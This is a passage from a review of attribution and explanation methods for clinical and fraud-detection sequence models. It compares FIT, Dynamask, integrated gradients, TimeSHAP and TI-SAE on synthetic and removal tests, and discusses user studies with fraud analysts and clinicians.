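The first term rewards information about the model's output, and the second penalizes every bit of the original record that $x'$ retains. A larger $\beta$ gives a shorter explanation.

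### When a known answer is open to dispute

The most common synthetic test in this field has three variables and two hidden states. The label depends on the second variable in one state and the third in the other, and never on the first. Researchers know this rule, yet they have disagreed about which inputs a correct explanation should highlight.

Tonekaboni and colleagues counted the relevant variable as important only when the state changes. FIT had an AUC of 0.80 and integrated gradients 0.57, because integrated gradients kept highlighting the variable for as long as the state lasted. Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the variable as important at every step, since the label always depends on it. Integrated gradients then reached 0.91, just behind Dynamask at 0.93, and FIT had at most 0.85. The second definition is closer to what the network needs for its prediction, while the first suits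 a doctor who wants to know when something changed.

Both definitions leave out the fact that the network has to infer the hidden state from the measurements. In Tonekaboni and colleagues' version, the averages of the second and third variables each differ by 2 between the states, which is more than two standard deviations. A network can therefore use the "irrelevant" variable to infer the state and decide which variable to use. A faithful explanation would then highlight both variables, but the test counts that as an error.

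Enguehard repeated the same experiment with a one-layer GRU like Crabbé and van der Schaar's but got figures that contradict theirs, and attributes the differences to errors in their original code.

| Method | Precision, Crabbé and van der Schaar | Recall | Precision, Enguehard | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
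| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Learned replacements | – | – | 0.89 | 0.78 |

In the corrected version, LIME and integrated gradients are the most precise methods, and Dynamask's advantage is in recall, the measure that favours nearly binary scores. Leung and colleagues found that Dynamask's area under the precision–recall curve also depends on how the evaluator treats ties, because Dynamask gives many inputs exactly the same value. On their version of the test, the area was 0.278 with one standard calculation and 0.038 with another.

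### Predicting death with the top readings replaced

Nobody knows which readings a network trained on real patients should use, so researchers replace the readings ranked most important and measure how much the predictions deteriorate. The table shows the fall in AUC after replacing each patient's 50 top-ranked readings. The columns come from different networks and selections of patients, so values can be compared only within a column. In the second column, the network predicts whether the patient is receiving ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure.

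| Method | GRU, death (Tonekaboni and colleagues) | LSTM, treatment (Tonekaboni and colleagues) | GRU, death (Leung and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | – | – | 0.099 |
| Dynamask | – | – | 0.082 |
| FIT | 0.133 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| Occlusion | 0.095 | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| Gradient-based Shapley values | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.056 | 0.068 | 0.020 |

On both GRUs, the methods designed for time series rank highest and the gradient methods lowest. On the only LSTM in the table, the order is reversed. The standard deviations for the LSTM are up to 0.017, so its ranking is uncertain, but FIT shows no advantage. The LSTM was also trained on a different task, so either the task or the network could explain the reversal. Leung and colleagues report that WinIT performs equally well on an LSTM trained on MIMIC-III.

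How a reading is replaced also affects the result. A neighbouring hour often contains nearly the same value, so Tonekaboni and colleagues overwrote the chosen reading and every later reading of that variable with the value just before it. Choosing hour 3 overwrites 46 readings, while choosing hour 47 overwrites two, so a method that prefers early hours deletes far more of the record.

Leung and colleagues point out this bias and offer two alternatives. One stops overwriting once the variable has moved by more than a standard deviation, and the other also fixes the total number of overwritten readings. The order of the gradient and removal methods changes across the three rules, but WinIT always stays first, though its AUC reduction shrinks from 0.099 to 0.076 under the first alternative. However, all three rules erase stretches of a variable, which is close to how WinIT computes its scores.

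They also found that integrated gradients mostly selects recent hours, and suggest that fading gradients are the likely reason. Enguehard's results suggest that the model may also rely more on those hours. When he masked the last 12 hours, his GRU no longer predicted death for any patient it had previously flagged, while masking early hours had little effect. If other GRUs behave similarly, integrated gradients is at least partly correct to favor recent hours.

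Enguehard's own comparison measured comprehensiveness, which is how far the predicted probability falls when the 20% of each record ranked most important is replaced. With zeros as replacements, his method scored 0.109, and none of the eight others exceeded 0.001. With the patient's average, it scored 0.015, and none of the others exceeded 0.0005. Replacing a fifth of the data with averages therefore lowered the predicted probability by a mean of only 1.5 percentage points, even when the best-scoring method chose which readings to replace. Either the patient's averages or the remaining readings preserve most of the information needed for the prediction.

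His ablation suggests that learning the replacements is not the main source of the gain. A mask that used zeros scored 0.096, compared with 0.109 for the learned replacements and 0.122 for a version of NN that reads only the past. Even when the test used patients' averages, the zero mask beat Dynamask, 0.0136 to 0.0002. Enguehard's explanation is that many measurements vary little over 48 hours, like the constant heart rate in the worked example, so a patient's own average still contains most of the information.

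These replacements also resemble the networks' training data more than a blank word resembles a sentiment LSTM's. Tonekaboni and colleagues filled missing vital signs with averages before training, and Enguehard repeated earlier values or inserted a standard one, so the training records contained both flat stretches and average values. The replacements therefore partly meet Madsen and colleagues' validity condition, although a record with averages scattered over a fifth of its hours is still unlike an ordinary chart.

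### Effects that cancel

A mask has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a reading that raised the predicted risk from one that lowered it, which Enguehard considers a limitation for health care. *TIMING* (2025) argues that the usual removal tests have the same defect, because they replace the highest-ranked readings together and opposite effects cancel.

Suppose that, in a model that adds up effects, a high lactate raises the risk by 0.30, good urine output lowers it by 0.30, and two minor readings raise it by 0.05 each. An explanation that correctly ranks lactate and urine output first scores 0, because removing both leaves the risk unchanged. An explanation that ranks the two minor readings first scores higher, at 0.10.

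The paper's replacement, cumulative prediction difference, removes readings one at a time and adds up the absolute change at each step. The first explanation then scores $0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60$ and the second 0.10. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, starts with the least important readings, so smaller changes are better. The infidelity score instead avoids cancellation by comparing signed predictions with signed changes.

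Integrated gradients outperforms the more recent methods on the new measures, although it came last in Leung and colleagues' test. Unlike a mask, it gives signed scores, so a doctor can see, for example, that urine output counted in the patient's favour. *TIMING* then modifies the method to account for the order of the readings.

The criticism is sound and applies to every joint removal test in this section. Adding up absolute changes stops increases and decreases from canceling out, but it also makes the measure more sensitive to off-distribution inputs. If a network's output jumps up and down as the record fills with unfamiliar values, each jump raises the total, whether or not the readings mattered to the original prediction.

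### Patterns instead of single readings

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, object that a grid of scores does not resemble the way doctors think. Their method, TI-SAE, describes a prediction with patterns that recur across patients, such as shock that requires drugs to maintain blood pressure. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's internal values from a few active components. Here there are 1,280 components, and each one has

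- up to four time windows of the form $g(t) = \exp\!\big(-(t-\mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)$, centred on hour $\mu$ with width $\sigma$
- a short list of variables, at most three when it rebuilds the values
- an activation that measures how strongly the pattern is present at each hour.

The autoencoder learns these patterns from the frozen clinical model without using its predictions. A separate selector then learns which patterns preserve the prediction when kept and lower the model's confidence when removed.

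Yeo and colleagues compared TI-SAE with established methods on five models, three prediction tasks and two databases, MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV. Four of the models are transformers, and the fifth, HyMaTE, combines a transformer with Mamba, a newer kind of sequence network. None is an LSTM or a GRU. The table shows the average change in the prediction after removing different fractions of the top-ranked readings. They replaced each removed reading with the patient's nearest value of the same variable.

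| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

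All the established methods in the table beat random selection, but by modest amounts. Integrated gradients beats random selection by 0.025 to 0.060, WinIT by 0.015 to 0.030 and Dynamask by 0.010 to 0.029. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, is even closer to random on most of the models. Small changes are expected because replacing a reading with its nearest neighbour is a mild perturbation.

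Integrated gradients does better than WinIT and Dynamask on all five models, whereas in Leung and colleagues' test it did worse than both. A transformer connects every hour to the output directly, so its gradients do not pass through a long chain of gates. But the comparison also put the other two methods at a disadvantage, because they are designed for a full grid of hourly values and these models receive an irregular list of events. Yeo and colleagues ran WinIT without its generator because that version worked best. Enguehard's masks and *TimeX++* performed close to random after similar adaptations, and Yeo and colleagues left them out because they doubted that the adaptations were reliable. These results show that the methods do not transfer easily to irregular records, but they are not evidence that the methods fail on a GRU with hourly inputs.

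TI-SAE has the highest score on four models, helped by a selector trained on nearly the same objective that the test measures. Applying that objective to the model's raw internal values scored only 0.038, so the objective alone does not explain the result. On STraTS, TI-SAE scores below WinIT and Dynamask. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to STraTS mixing the variables too thoroughly for the patterns to separate them.

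### What clinicians were asked

The main experiments on FIT, WinIT, Dynamask and learned replacements rely on synthetic series and removal tests. Enguehard also compared his averaged scores with the medical literature, which supports the importance of bicarbonate, platelets and systolic blood pressure but is divided on the anion gap, another of his highest-ranked measurements. This comparison checks plausibility, and no clinician took part.

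Yeo and colleagues had four clinicians rate 30 of the pattern names, which a language model had written. The average marks were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The clinicians also compared two written explanations for each of 50 patients. A language model wrote one from TI-SAE's patterns and the other from integrated gradients, with the same patient data available for both. By majority vote, the clinicians preferred TI-SAE for its clinical reasoning and its usefulness for action, but the two were nearly tied on faithfulness.

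Clinicians are well placed to judge the first two qualities. They cannot see what the network computed, so their votes provide little evidence about faithfulness, which is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. Much of the preference also came from the pattern names. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the comparison without the names, TI-SAE no longer clearly beat scores for single readings. They warn that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any input. The clinicians were not asked in either task to treat a patient, question an alarm or find a mistake in the model.

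## Payment fraud: explaining alerts to the people who decide

A fraud analyst who receives an alert has to approve or reject the payment, usually within about a minute, and later records show whether the decision was right. Researchers can therefore measure whether an explanation improves the decision, which the studies of intensive-care records did not attempt. Much of this work comes from Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company. Its researchers developed a method for explaining recurrent networks and tested explanations of a different kind of model with working analysts.

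### Switching off parts of an account's history

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) applies Shapley values to a whole sequence of events. The usual SHAP software explains a single input. If an analyst applies that software to the latest payment and holds the network's hidden state fixed, it assigns all the credit to that payment's features and none to the account's history.

TimeSHAP treats the history as a grid, with a row for each feature and a column for each event. It can switch off a whole event, one feature throughout the history, or a single cell, such as the amount of the latest payment. It does this by replacing the real values with each feature's average in the training data.

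The scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the real history and its output on a history made only of average events. No real account has a history like that, so the method runs the network on inputs unlike its training data. It is also not obvious how to average a category such as transaction type.

Exact Shapley values require running the network on every subset of events. Ten events have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets. If the seven oldest are treated as one group, there are four items and $2^4 = 16$ subsets. The explanation then gives a score to each of the three most recent events and a single score to the group.

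TimeSHAP decides where the group should end by splitting the history in two, starting with only the latest event on the recent side. Two parts have four subsets (neither, the older part, the recent part, or both), so the older part's Shapley value is easy to compute. If the size of this value is below a chosen tolerance, the older events become one group. Otherwise the next event moves to the recent side and the calculation repeats. In the ten-event example, the search tries three splits. The outputs for the full and the empty history are the same each time, so the search needs eight model runs, and the whole explanation takes at most 24 instead of 1,024.

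The tolerance applies to the older events' total. If one old event raises the score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, the total is zero, so TimeSHAP would group them and show neither.

Scoring single cells requires more grouping, because even 60 events with 10 features make 600 cells. TimeSHAP scores events and features first, then gives separate scores only to cells where an important event meets an important feature. With two important events and three important features, this reduces the grid to 13 items, which have 8,192 possible subsets.

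### What the account-takeover model relied on

Bento and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of a customer's bank account. The network turns categories into lists of numbers, passes each event through a GRU layer (similar to but distinct from an LSTM), and ends with a feed-forward classifier. The data contained about 20 million events, roughly 70% logins, 20% transactions and 10% "enrolments", such as a new device or a changed password. On the test set, the network caught 79.9% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 0.89% of legitimate cases.

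The researchers measured the effect of grouping on 1,000 histories that the network had flagged.

| | No grouping | Tolerance of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of items to score | 138.5 | 14 |
| Histories short enough for exact values | 10.0% | 58.3% |
| Standard deviation over ten runs, relative to the mean | 1.71 | 0.98 |

For longer histories, TimeSHAP estimates the values from 32,000 random subsets, so the scores change from run to run. Grouping reduces this variation, but the standard deviation is still about as large as the mean score. Although events with scores near zero may inflate the ratio of the two, an analyst should be wary of drawing strong conclusions from one run on a long history.

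On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%. Post-hoc methods that hold the history fixed would give the latest event 100%. Bento and colleagues say this of other post-hoc methods in general, but occlusion and integrated gradients can also score earlier events.

For one flagged account, an analyst who examined only the latest payment would have missed the main evidence behind the network's score. The network scored the account 0.84 after 286 events, but the payment under review contributed only 0.001. An enrolment four events earlier contributed 0.48, and a login and two transactions followed it. Fraud experts recognise this sequence as typical of a stolen account.

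The method also attributed part of the score to the customer's age, which added 0.090 on average, about the same as the type of event (0.092) and less than the type of transaction (0.29). This gave the researchers a reason to check whether the model made more mistakes about older customers. A later audit found that false positive rates were higher for them, though the paper does not give the size of the difference. The attribution alone could not have shown this, because a model can use age without making more mistakes about older people.

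Two other features scored zero in every history, and both had the same value throughout the data. Replacing such a feature with its average changes nothing, as with the constant heart rate that Dynamask missed, so the zeros do not show whether the network relied on it.

Bento and colleagues judged the explanations mainly by whether they agreed with what fraud experts know, which tests plausibility. They did not plant a known pattern or compare the scores with those of other methods.

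### Three analysts and a fraud score

Several of the same researchers then asked whether explanations help analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed payments for an online retailer. The retailer's model was a variant of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no recurrent memory. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people use attributions, not about how faithfully any method describes an LSTM.

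The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, then the details with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. It came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method designed for decision trees. The researchers chose payments the model was uncertain about, half of them fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

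| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Legitimate payments rejected (%) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0 | 35.9 | 15.7 | 59.5 |
| With score | 200 | 51.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 44.6 |
| With score and LIME | 300 | 58.6 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 50.3 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5 | 25.6 | 12.7 | 43.0 |
| With score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 | 45.7 |

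The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy almost to chance. Explanations appeared to recover 6 to 9 points of the loss, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so some of the extra speed may have come from practice.

SHAP and TreeInterpreter explained the same model, but on average only 53% of the features they listed were the same. Analysts who received different lists would have seen different reasons for the same score, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

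### The same retailer with a realistic fraud rate

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods. They used the real fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and showed 500 payments in each condition. Analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two new conditions tested whether the content of an explanation matters. One listed random features of the payment, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

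They also replaced accuracy as the main measure with "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue from perfect decisions. They assumed that a legitimate customer brings in four times the value of the payment over the long term. In this calculation, approving a fraudulent \$100 payment costs \$300, while rejecting a legitimate one costs only \$80 because the customer often pays another way and usually returns.

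Suppose an analyst reviews ten \$100 payments, two of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in $8 \times \$400 = \$3{,}200$. Missing both frauds gives the same 80% accuracy as rejecting two legitimate payments, but a regret of 600/3,200 (18.8%) rather than 160/3,200 (5%).

| Information shown | Regret (%) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (%) | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 5.9 |
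| With score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 2.2 |
| With score and SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 3.2 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 2.8 |
| With score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 2.6 |
| With score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 1.2 |
| With score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 1.6 |

This time the score raised accuracy by nearly 6 points, after lowering it by 11 in the first experiment. It also saved 28 seconds per decision. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalation, so about 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer payments.

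None of the real explanations significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by 16 and 14 seconds. Real explanations did no better than lists of random features, so whatever they revealed about the model did not help the analysts decide.

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance at this fraud rate. Approving every payment would be correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If fraudulent and legitimate payments had the same average value, this policy would also produce a regret of 13.2%, worse than any condition in the table.

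The analysts nonetheless felt more confident with explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest regret, although the difference was not significant. The analysts rated the random and irrelevant explanations as poor, but being able to tell good explanations from bad ones did not change the quality of their decisions.

Interviews suggest why the explanations took up analysts' time without helping them. One analyst stopped using explanations that did not make sense, while another read each one carefully and checked it against the payment. The analysts wanted to know how well the highlighted features matched their team's past decisions, which attributions do not show.

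Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast between the experiments to the changes in design. They describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not. The two experiments' results therefore differ less on explanations than on the score. It is unclear which change made the difference, because many conditions changed at once and the analysts had already taken part in the first experiment.

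The second experiment had only three analysts, so it cannot rule out a small benefit. It also covered only payments for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and the analysts received no feedback that might have taught them to use the explanations better. But it is good evidence against assuming that a list of important features will improve decisions.

### Trials with professionals since 2025

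*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts using the system found SHAP charts slow to interpret, so a language model now turns the SHAP scores into a short written summary. The analysts reported that they could form a first hypothesis faster. This feedback came from daily use, not a controlled trial, and whether their decisions improved was not measured.

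The closest medical study, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used an LSTM trained on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict whether a ward patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians saw five synthetic patients with three kinds of explanation: integrated gradients, counterfactuals (changes to the record that would lower the predicted risk) and rules.

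Participants rated their agreement that an explanation increased their trust in the model on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 0.54 for integrated gradients, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. They also ranked the five measurements they considered most important, before and after each explanation. On average, they moved 0.81 measurements after seeing integrated gradients, 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after counterfactuals, so after most explanations they moved at most one of the five.

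An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so the study did not test whether participants could recognise a false alarm. This matters because greater trust is useful only when the model is right. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared professionals' decisions with and without attributions from an LSTM.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, did measure decisions. They studied a deep-learning model that recommends insulin doses from several days of hospital records. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the model's dose, and finally with both the dose and an explanation. The explanations used a version of Shapley values that also scores pairs of inputs. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

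| Help given | Average error (units) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Model's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Model's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The full system significantly reduced the error compared with no help, mainly among junior clinicians. The further gain from the explanation, 0.12 units, was not significant. The clinicians saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so familiarity may account for part of the improvement.

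Brain surgeons showed a similar pattern with images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the important pixels. Of the decisions they changed because of the map, 31% were wrong.

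For ten cases, He and colleagues also showed clinicians deliberately faulty explanations. These explanations weakened the system's benefit and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior clinicians. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it is unclear how much the explanations worsened the doses themselves. The random lists had no such effect on the fraud analysts, who were experienced and rated the lists as poor.

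Even the correct explanations in the insulin study may not describe the model faithfully. He and colleagues added constraints that pushed the scores towards medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and the blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation scored this as a reason for less insulin, which makes no medical sense, and the constrained version scored it as a reason for more. The original score may have been an error in the explanation, but the model may also have learned the wrong relationship, in which case the constraint would have hidden a fault the clinician needed to know about.
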